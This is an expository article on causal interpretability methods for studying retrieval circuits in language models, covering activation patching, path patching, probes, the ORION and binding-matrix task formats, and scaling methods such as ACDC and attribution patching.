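# Causal analysis of retrieval circuits across language models, and the case for a shared modular decomposition

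## Retrieval in a transformer and how interventions reveal it

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. Much of its practical use depends on retrieval, which means finding one item in a long prompt when another part of the prompt requires it, such as a date in a contract or the right variable in a half-written program. A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the item, but not how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network, tries to explain this process. Its main tool is the causal intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output.

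In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran such interventions on 18 open models. They concluded that, at the final position of the prompt, a model's middle layers represent the question and its later layers then fetch the answer from the text. They called this account universal, meaning that it held across models and across tasks as different as reading a story and completing code. The strength of the evidence for the account, and for its universality, depends on what interventions can show.

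### A small retrieval task

Consider this prompt:

> Christopher is a veterinarian in Valencia. Question: What is the city? Answer:

The model should continue with "Valencia". The opening sentence is the context, C, and the question is the request, R. Models process text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The answer token, written R(C), is the single token that correctly answers the request in that context. If the question asks for the person's name instead, the answer is "Christopher". If the original question follows a story about Maria, a baker in Lisbon, the answer is "Lisbon". Requests and contexts can be combined freely, and each pairing has its own answer, so an experimenter can tell from the output which request the model applied to which context.

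### The parts of a transformer that matter for retrieval

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the prompt. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds to it, first the output of the layer's attention heads and then the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Writing $z_k^l$ for the vector at position $k$ after layer $l$,

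$$z_k^l = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^l + m_k^l$$

where $a_k^l$ is what attention adds and $m_k^l$ is what the MLP adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token, the final position of the prompt, into a probability for every possible next token.

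Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $t'$:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix and writes the result into the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys thus determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it carries over. An MLP works on each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,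 2026) covers the variants in modern models (shared keys and values, gated MLPs, normalisation steps). The additive picture still holds for these variants, at least as a good approximation.

The most important rule for retrieval is that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the Valencia prompt, the vectors over "Christopher" and "Valencia" are therefore the same whichever question follows. The model can't have singled out the city by then, so it must do so at the question or later. This no longer holds if the question comes before the story. The same rule makes the last token a convenient place to intervene. No earlier position attends to it, so a researcher can replace its vector without changing anything the model has computed over the context.

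### Activation patching

Activation patching does this kind of replacement with material from another prompt.

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and store its internal activations.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, the target. At one chosen place, overwrite the activation with the stored one, and let the rest of the computation proceed normally.
3. Read the output and compare it with what the model produces without the swap.

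Variengien and Winsor write the result as $\mathcal{M}(x \mid A \leftarrow A(x'))$, the output on target $x$ when activation $A$ takes the value it had on source $x'$. The operation is also called an interchange intervention. $A$ can be a whole residual-stream vector, the output of a single head or MLP, or something smaller.

The source is the Valencia prompt, and the target is "Maria is a baker in Lisbon. Question: What is the person's name? Answer:". The patch copies the last token's residual stream at some layer from the source to the target. If the output stays "Maria", the copied vector held nothing at that layer that could change the answer. If it becomes "Valencia", the source's answer had already reached the last token and was copied with it. If it becomes "Lisbon", which is the right answer to neither prompt, the vector must have carried the request for a city, and the later layers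 must have applied that request to Maria's story. Variengien and Winsor call this last outcome request-patching, and the two-step account depends on it.

A patch can only detect differences between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts is part of the hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates where it handles the language. Neither experiment can detect components that work identically in both prompts, such as whatever registers that the answer should be a place. The results also provide no evidence about kinds of prompts the researcher didn't try.

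Patching also runs in two directions, using a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" prompt that doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If the answer depends on two components, A and B, both working, then corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one of them recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no visible effect.

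The case where either component is enough is common in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over a job only after researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a vital component can look fairly dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the point as a theorem about an idealised network. In that network, the success of a patch depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two prompts, while the damage from removing the component depends on the size of its contribution on the current prompt, and neither quantity bounds the other.

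Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. An activation in layer 20 already contains the effects of layers 1 to 19, so restoring it can restore the behaviour even if layer 20 contributed nothing. This is unavoidable for the residual stream at the last token, because the vector is a sum of everything written there so far. A successful patch at layer 16 shows that the request has reached the last token by that layer, but not that the model worked it out there. Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of that processing happens earlier, over the tokens of the question. Likewise, an output of "Lisbon" shows that one vector is enough to redirect the model, but a different experiment is needed to test whether retrieval would fail without that vector.

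### Causal tracing and path patching

Causal tracing is a variant of this method that uses a single prompt and corrupts it with noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study facts a model learned in training, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 over the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

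This is denoising, so it tests only sufficiency. It is also less precise than a swap between two well-formed prompts, because noise damages everything about the subject at once and the experimenter can't hold some properties fixed while changing others. Meng and colleagues reported similar results under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can recover the right completion unaided. They recommend paired prompts instead, and most later work on retrieval uses them.

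Path patching is finer than either. When a researcher swaps the output of a head, every later component that reads it sees the change. Path patching swaps what travels along one connection and leaves the other connections as they were. It can separate two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching: component A may influence the output only through component B, or A may influence the output directly while B amplifies the signal. The part of a component's influence that passes through no other component is its direct effect. (Usage wobbles a little here. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, let their "direct" paths run through MLPs and excluded only those through other attention heads.)

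*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to sets of paths. A researcher names the paths thought to matter, feeds all the others from an unrelated input and measures how much the output changes. If the hypothesis is complete, the output shouldn't change at all. This tests whether the named paths are jointly sufficient. It shows where the important information flows, but not what the components compute.

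### Decodable information and used information

An easier way to study an activation is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property off it. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses it. In the Valencia prompt, a probe might well read "Christopher" off the last token, although the question is about the city and the name plays no part in the answer.

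In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a property can be easy to decode from a model's representations yet matter little to its predictions. They used linear probes to decode grammatical properties from the final representations of BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Then they removed the directions the probes relied on and checked whether word prediction got worse. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, with the probe scoring 85% where always guessing the more common label would score 59%, but removing this information left word prediction at 94.2%. When the word to be predicted was hidden from the model, the same removal lowered accuracy by about a point, so it is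 slightly too strong to call the information unused in general. But across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much a property mattered to word prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the original experiments with the same overall outcome.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places probes and interventions on different rungs of evidence. A probe shows that an activation correlates with a property. An intervention such as patching shows that changing the activation changes the output, on the prompts tested. Neither shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, since interventions elsewhere in the network might have the same effect.

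### Circuits, and what early studies found in single models

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. The best-known example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the shop, Tom handed a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Anna", the name that isn't repeated. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They also proposed that a circuit should perform the task as well as the full model, contain every component the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant. Their circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of their tests.

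A circuit that performs well need not be the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare words also helped on common ones. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, so structural differences between circuits are weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

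Induction heads are the closest thing the field has to a standard component. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on repeated random text. After A has been followed by B, the head responds to a second A by attending to the B and making B more likely as the next token. This is a simple form of retrieval, with the current token as the request. The paper's evidence that these heads drive learning from the prompt was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while a model of 3 billion kept some ability. The standard account of the mechanism is incomplete. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues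 tested its minimal version in a two-layer model, the paths it specifies explained 28% of the induction heads' effect, and a first round of added paths raised that to 49%.

Early studies of factual recall examined answers stored in the model's weights, with the prompt supplying only a subject and a relation. Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the facts while the model processes the subject's last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then blocked attention from the prompt's last token to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Information about the relation reached the last token first, and information about the subject followed in higher layers, where blocking it cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. This is the same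 order as in the two-step account, first what the prompt asks for and then the content, though here most of the content comes from the weights rather than the prompt.

These results came from one or two models each, and not all of them generalise. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on more models and found that in Qwen models early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do. However, one of their tests, which cut those attention layers out of the restored run, barely reduced the effect. They attribute this to a weakness of the test.

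### Four claims of universality

Universality is the claim that separately trained models come to solve a task in the same way, at a stated level of description. The level is what people tend to leave out. For retrieval, at least four different claims go under the name, roughly from weak to strong:

- The models behave alike, so that each gives the answer token R(C).
- The models go through the same steps in the same order across their layers, for example representing the request before fetching the answer.
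- The same information passes from one step to the next, for example a description of the wanted item in every model, and not a description in one and a position in the list in another.
- The same kinds of components do the work, such as heads with matching functions.

Shared behaviour is not enough to show that networks share an internal mechanism. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face all get the sums right, but one group of researchers reported that they use entirely disjoint circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, arguing that their internal representations have equivalent shapes.

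The phrase "the same information" also needs care, because two models can encode the same content along different directions in their residual streams. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), copies of a small model trained from different random starting points share features only after a rotation of the space. Such a finding still allows the claim that the models encode the same content. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models share algorithms, from strong universality, where their representations also converge, and judge the weak form better supported.

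The four claims also don't form a strict hierarchy, since two models can match in content but differ in organisation. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found that the same concepts had dedicated circuitry in both, but that different layers processed them. With only two models, the comparison can't establish what caused the difference.

Sameness of components is the hardest to define, since head 7 in layer 3 of one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing heads by what they do, their position in the model, when they appear in training, which components they work with and their location in weight space. Trott tried this on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, a building block of induction, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random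 seeds each. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens, but their layer varied considerably. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and considers this evidence necessary but not sufficient to conclude that they do the same job.

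## One abstract format for tasks from different domains

Researchers who study a circuit in a single model usually write prompts for one task and work out by hand what each swap should produce. This is impractical with 18 models and 15 tasks, because someone would have to decide separately for news articles, Python code and short stories what counts as swapping the question, and the results would be hard to compare. Variengien and Winsor avoided this with ORION (Organized Retrieval Operations for Neural Networks), a collection of prompts they introduced in their 2023 preprint and kept in the ICLR 2025 version. Its 15 tasks come from six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, induction (completing a repeated pattern) and code with type hints. Every prompt has an abstract description in one common format, and the experiments operate on that description.

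### Contexts as tables, requests as queries

The description is a pair (C, R), with the context C written as a table. For the Valencia story it looks like this:

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character's job |

The request R is a query in the style of SQL, the standard language for databases. "What is the city of the story?" becomes

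`SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role=City`

A request therefore specifies the column to read (Name), the column to search (Role) and the value to search for (City). Applying the request to the table gives R(C), which is "Valencia".

Variengien and Winsor wrote the abstract description before the text. For the question-answering tasks, they sampled a name, job, city, season, time of day and action from lists of three to five values each. They also sampled an order for introducing these values and an example story to imitate. GPT-4 then wrote 100 stories of under 150 words that included all six values. The questions cover only the name, job and city. Because the answers come from the sampled values, nobody has to label the stories, and a program can compute the right answer to any question about any story.

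### The Valencia and Cusco prompts

Suppose prompt 1 contains the Valencia story and a request for the city. Prompt 2 contains a story about Michael, an architect in Cusco, and a request for the main character's job. Pairing each story with each request gives four possible answers. The table shows what each answer would indicate if a researcher copied the last token's vector from prompt 1 into the run on prompt 2.

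| Formula | Output | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| R2(C2) | architect | The copied vector made no difference to the answer. |
| R1(C1) | Valencia | The finished answer to prompt 1 came across. |
| R1(C2) | Cusco | The request for a city came across, and later layers applied it to the Cusco story (request-patching). |
| R2(C1) | veterinarian | Information about the Valencia story came across, and later layers applied prompt 2's request for a job to it. |

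"Veterinarian" is the strangest of the four outputs, but the architecture doesn't rule it out. Prompt 2 still contains the question about the job, so later layers could read it again, and the copied vector could in principle contain a summary of the other story. Variengien and Winsor score only the other three outputs. Request-patching predicts "veterinarian" if the patch goes the other way, from prompt 2 into prompt 1.

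The wording at the end of the prompt also affects what a patch can show. In ORION's base version, the job question ends with "The main character is a professional", so the last word already indicates much of the request before any layer has run. In another version, every prompt ends with the same phrase and an opening quotation mark, so the last token is the same for every question and information about the request can reach it only through attention. This version is a cleaner test, but only larger models can solve it.

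### Five rules for the prompts

Variengien and Winsor designed the collection to follow five rules. One of them, *Structured*, requires every prompt to have a description as a table and a query. Without that description, a researcher could still run the patch but would have to decide by hand what it should produce, and a single experiment could no longer cover all the tasks.

They consider *decomposable* the most important rule. For any two prompts in a task, both mixed answers, R1(C2) and R2(C1), must exist. If the Cusco story mentioned no city, a request for a city copied into it would have no right answer, so the model's output could not count as evidence for or against request-patching.

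The *single token* rule covers more than its name suggests. The answer has to be one token, so that a single prediction reveals it. In addition, two different requests must have different answers in the same context:

$$R_1 = R_2 \iff R_1(C_1) = R_2(C_1)$$

Suppose a recipe needs 4 cups of flour and 4 cups of sugar. If a patch carries a request for sugar into a prompt that asks about flour, the model outputs "4" whether or not the patch worked.

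*Monotasking* means that exactly one line of the table matches the request. If Michael moved from Cusco to Lima halfway through, a request for the city would have two defensible answers. To measure accuracy, we would have to choose between them arbitrarily, and an output of "Lima" would be hard to classify.

*Flexible* describes the whole collection of tasks, which has to span several domains and levels of difficulty. Individual patches would work without this range, but researchers couldn't test whether a result holds across tasks or compare small models with large ones. GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) solves the base question-answering task perfectly, while only models above roughly 6 billion parameters exceed 70% accuracy on every task.

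Automatic tests in the code check the decomposable, single-token and monotasking rules, but the example induction prompt that Variengien and Winsor print seems to break one of them. It pairs ten random strings with ten others, and two of the keys share the value "YRodj" while two more share "jjVAE". It's unclear whether the tests missed this or the printed example differs from the data the researchers used.

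The rules also allow different contexts to have the same answer. Each city comes from a list of three to five, so between a fifth and a third of random story pairs should share a city. If prompt 1 asks for the city and both stories take place in Cusco, "Cusco" is the correct answer in either story, so the output wouldn't show whether the patch copied prompt 1's answer or its request. Two random prompts may also ask the same question, in which case a successful patch looks like no effect. Variengien and Winsor draw their pairs uniformly at random, so their averages include such cases. These coincidences could explain a low score for R1(C2), but not one near 100%.

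### Fitting the other domains

| Domain (number of tasks) | Context | Request | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (3) | A short story | A question about the name, job or city | Christopher |
| Translation (3) | An English article about several people | Part of the translation, stopping just before a name | Thomas |
| Variable binding (3) | A recipe with 4 cups of flour, 2 of sugar and 6 of chocolate chips | "We'll add the number of cups of flour (" | 4 |
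| Type hints (3) | Python variables, such as K for a rectangle and P for a circle | The start of a call to a function that takes a rectangle | K |
| Induction (1) | Ten pairs of random strings, five times over in shuffled order | The first half of one pair | The first token of the second half |
| Factual recall (2) | Muhammad Ali | On which continent did he live? | America |

The search condition varies a lot in difficulty. In the induction task, the model only has to match a string it has already seen. In the translation tasks, each person's searchable attribute is the sentence that mentions them, so the model has to match a passage in French, Spanish or German to its English original. The variable-binding prompts imitate a step that might occur while a model writes out the solution to a school maths problem.

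The type-hint tasks may hide an additional step. The request names a function, and the function's definition earlier in the prompt specifies the class of object it accepts, which determines the kind of variable the model must look for. Because the function definitions are the same in every prompt, the format treats all of this as one request, `WHERE Type=Rectangle`. A model might perform two lookups, or it might guess the class from the function's name, and the abstract description is the same in both cases.

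### Factual recall and the order of the prompt

Factual recall fits the format worst because the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to know, for example, where Muhammad Ali lived. Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that these prompts don't clearly separate context from request. Strictly, they say, the context is a single entity and the request asks for one of its attributes, so there is nothing to filter and the query has no `WHERE` part. The task therefore tests whether a model separates the relation from the subject, not whether it can search a text.

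The domain also needed new data. Meng and colleagues had released a standard set of facts, CounterFact, with their work on causal tracing, but most of its relations apply only to some subjects. An athlete has no capital city, for example, so the mixed answers that the decomposable rule requires often don't exist. Variengien and Winsor built two replacements, one with questions about countries and the other with questions about the gender, continent and nationality of famous people. They kept an entity only if GPT-2 answered every question about it correctly, which left 94 countries and 243 of 4,000 people. Larger models can probably answer the questions too, but this filter also selects for the best-known facts. Attributes such as continent and gender have few possible values, so two people will often share an answer, and a copied answer will then look like a copied request.

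In prompts such as "What was the country of Fela Kuti?", the relation comes before the subject, so the vectors at the name's tokens can already depend on the relation. ORION's question-first task similarly puts the question before the context. Its table and query are the same as those of the other question-answering tasks, but the model may process the prompt differently.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, they could copy the query vectors of selected attention heads into another prompt, and the model usually picked the item that matched the copied question. When the question came first, copying these vectors almost never worked, and further interventions suggested that the model had instead marked matching items as it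 read the list. Two prompts with the same abstract description can thus lead to different computations, so a shared description can't by itself establish a shared mechanism.

### The binding matrix

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses a narrower format that records order. A context consists of entity groups, such as a person and what that person loves. The groups form the rows of a binding matrix **G**, in which $G_i^j$ is the entity with role $j$ in group $i$. All entities are distinct. A question names a query entity, and the answer is the target entity in the same row. A template turns the matrix and the question into text. The ten tasks include music festivals, laboratory experiments and objects in boxes, with up to 20 groups in a prompt. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) later applied the same tasks to 22 models. Nine of the tasks have three roles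 and one has two, and any role can be the target, so there are 29 datasets.

ORION's query language can express these questions too, for example as `SELECT Drink FROM Context WHERE Person=Tim`. But ORION doesn't give a line's place in the table any role in the query. In the binding matrix the row number is an explicit variable, so a researcher can build prompts in which the name and the row point to different answers. Here the left matrix describes the target prompt and the right one the source:

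$$
\mathbf{G} = \begin{bmatrix} \text{Ann} & \text{ale} \\ \text{Joe} & \text{jam} \\ \text{Pete} & \text{pie} \\ \text{Tim} & \text{tea} \end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\mathbf{G}' = \begin{bmatrix} \text{Joe} & \text{ale} \\ \text{Ann} & \text{pie} \\ \text{Pete} & \text{jam} \\ \text{Tim} & \text{tea} \end{bmatrix}
$$

The question is what Tim loves in the target prompt and what Ann loves in the source prompt. After the last token's vector is copied from source to target, four answers are informative. "Tea" means the answer did not change. "Ale" means the vector carried Ann's name, since Ann loves ale in the target. "Jam" means it carried the row number, since Ann is in the second row of the source and jam is in the second row of the target. "Pie" means it carried something that identifies pie itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the mechanisms behind the last three answers lexical, positional and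 reflexive.

In ORION's notation, "ale" is R1(C2), the result that request-patching predicts, and "jam" has no name. The stories are ambiguous too. If both stories introduce the city first, a vector that carries "the first item" leads to Cusco, just as one that carries "the city" does. The order of the elements varies between stories, so some pairs distinguish these explanations, but Variengien and Winsor's scores average over all pairs.

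The binding-matrix pairs can't show how a patch produces the output "pie". The word is the source's answer and also occurs in the target, so the patch might carry either a pointer to the word in the target or an answer that the source run had already retrieved. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a second set of prompts, in which the source's answer doesn't occur in the target, to distinguish the two. ORION's stories provide this control whenever the cities differ. Valencia appears nowhere in the Cusco story, so if a patch produces that output, it must have carried the answer itself.

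### What a shared description has to supply

For a patch to have the same interpretation in every task, the task description needs variables that a researcher can set independently. CounterFact doesn't meet this requirement because the choice of subject restricts the choice of relation. The same problem can be harder to notice in ordinary prompts. For example, if Ann is always in the second row, researchers can't tell from any experiment whether the model uses her name or her row.

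Every task also needs the same variables. If "request" meant a question in one task and a place in a list in another, similar patching results would provide little evidence of a common mechanism. ORION meets this requirement well for stories, recipes and code, but only loosely for factual recall.

Finally, rival explanations must predict different outputs on the same pair of prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues partly ensure this by using lists with no items in common and by making the source answer, the target answer and the expected answer after the patch all differ.

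Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, go further. Their source story asks where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and the fact that she is in the office is in row 14. In the target story Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (row 14) and Carol is in the hall. After a patch, "office" indicates a copied answer, "garden" indicates that Alice's name came across, and "kitchen" indicates the row number. No explanation predicts "hall", which serves as a reference. The reference matters because a patch can raise or lower the scores of all the places at once. Kale and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the name as

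$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the model's raw score for a word. They also rotate the places through the different roles, so that a general bias towards "garden" can't produce the result. In the Cusco prompt "Michael" could serve as such a reference. It's in the story, but neither prompt asks for it and none of the four combined answers contains it.

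### Requests that the format leaves out

Variengien and Winsor acknowledge the limitation that each request filters on a single attribute. "Which architect lives in Cusco?" needs two conditions if the context contains several architects and several people from Cusco. The binding tasks don't cover this case, even though a question such as "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" mentions two entities. Each entity occurs in only one group, so either is enough to find the answer.

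Kale and colleagues' question about the ball falls outside the format for a different reason. The question never mentions Alice, so the model has to retrieve her name first and then use it for a second lookup. A single `WHERE` condition can't represent this intermediate result.

ORION also leaves out requests with several matching items or none. Sen Sharma and colleagues use a broader format that covers both. A condition such as "is a fruit" selects any number of items, and a separate step then picks the first, picks the last, counts them or checks whether there are any. This format allows experiments that ORION can't run. When they added the query vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" together, the model selected a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. When the source list contained no item that matched its question, copying the query vectors still made the model choose the matching item from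 the target list 80% of the time. The vectors can't have carried a finished answer, because the source list didn't contain one. ORION's monotasking rule requires every request to have an answer in its own context, which excludes this second test.

Results from tasks with one answer may not hold for tasks with several. Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that were trained the same way but handled attention and token position differently. When the task was to return the value for one of four keys, a model with position information in every layer scored 97.0%, and a model with it only in short-range layers scored 88.2%. When the task was to return several values for one key, the first model scored 35.0 and the second scored 80.8.

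Most real answers are also longer than one token. ORION checks only the next token, which in the induction task is only the beginning of the right string. After the model produces that token, the last position in the prompt moves forward, and the model has to continue the answer from a new vector. Variengien and Winsor leave open whether request and retrieval stay separate from one generated token to the next.

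## How patching is run across many models

With a shared task description, one program can generate and score the same experiment for every model. But patching needs a separate run for every place a researcher wants to test, and the scores have to be comparable between a 12-layer model and an 80-layer one.

### The number of runs

For each task and model, Variengien and Winsor made 100 patches at every layer, which comes to 3,200 patched runs per task in a 32-layer model and 8,000 in an 80-layer one. The compute per run also grows roughly in proportion to the model's parameter count, so running a 70-billion-parameter model takes several hundred times as much compute as running GPT-2 small. This is still manageable because the number of runs grows only with the number of layers.

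Testing individual attention heads takes more compute. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads has 1,152 heads, and testing each one on 200 prompt pairs takes 230,400 runs.

Testing the connections between components takes even more runs. Every component can read what every earlier component wrote to the residual stream, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs but 32,491 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Testing them all on 200 pairs would take about 6.5 million runs. By the same count, the model with 1,152 heads has about 2 million connections and would need about 400 million runs. Testing single neurons is even less practical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that one prompt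 of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Greedy pruning with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC. It removes connections one at a time:

1. Start with every connection in place and choose a threshold τ.
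2. Begin at the output and work backwards. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what travels along it with its value from the source run.
3. Measure how far the model's output distribution now is from the full model's. If the distance grew by less than τ, cut the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. After the last component, keep the surviving connections as the circuit.

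On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. But ACDC still has to test every connection, and each test depends on the earlier cuts. In one case, the order in which it visited connections affected the result. Conmy and colleagues also found that it was very sensitive to the choice of source prompts and failed outright in some settings.

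### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by estimating the effect of every patch at once. Let $M$ be the score of interest, for example the difference between two answers' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Let $a$ be a component's activation in the target run and $a'$ its activation in the source run. Then the estimated effect of the patch is

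$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from $a$ to $a'$. One run on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, then gives all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to connections and kept those with the largest estimates, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP).

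The assumption of a constant rate often fails. Suppose a head puts 99% of its attention on one word, and the source activation would lower that word's attention score by 6 units. The softmax is nearly flat at 99%, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 6 percentage points, but the real drop is about 79. Kramár and colleagues found this error frequently for queries and keys, which determine where a retrieval head attends. Their corrected method recomputes the softmax and uses the linear estimate only after it. They also describe a second failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in one makes an important component look irrelevant.

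In a four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Yet EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is possible because a method only needs to rank the connections roughly correctly to select the right ones. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard.

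Attribution patching's error differs between models, so two models with the same mechanism could receive different attribution scores. This matters for any claim of universality. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. On the task of completing a sentence with the name that isn't repeated, the error was 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 22% in Pythia-410M. On factual recall it was 42% and 69%. In GPT-2 small, one attention head ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

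Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and correct for it with a second-order term:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. The correction doubles the number of backward passes. It cut the error on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4%. In Pythia-410M, however, the patches were so large that the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

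Another remedy is to measure some effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign. They run real patches on a small sample of components, take the median error and shift the remaining estimates by it. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to run real patches on the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts, and corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in estimates of effects averaged over many factual prompts.

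### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues address the flat-gradient problem by taking gradients at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the token embeddings of the target prompt, $z$, with those of the source prompt, $z'$. The score for a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

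where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is a loss, such as the score with its sign reversed. With $m = 5$, the value they recommend, the model processes mixtures that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% target. If a gradient is flat at the target, one of the other mixtures will probably reveal the effect. The cost is about five times that of EAP, whatever the number of connections.

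The mixtures also allow the use of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one output distribution is from another and applies to any task. Plain EAP can't use it because in an unpatched run the divergence from the normal output is at its minimum, zero, so every gradient is also zero.

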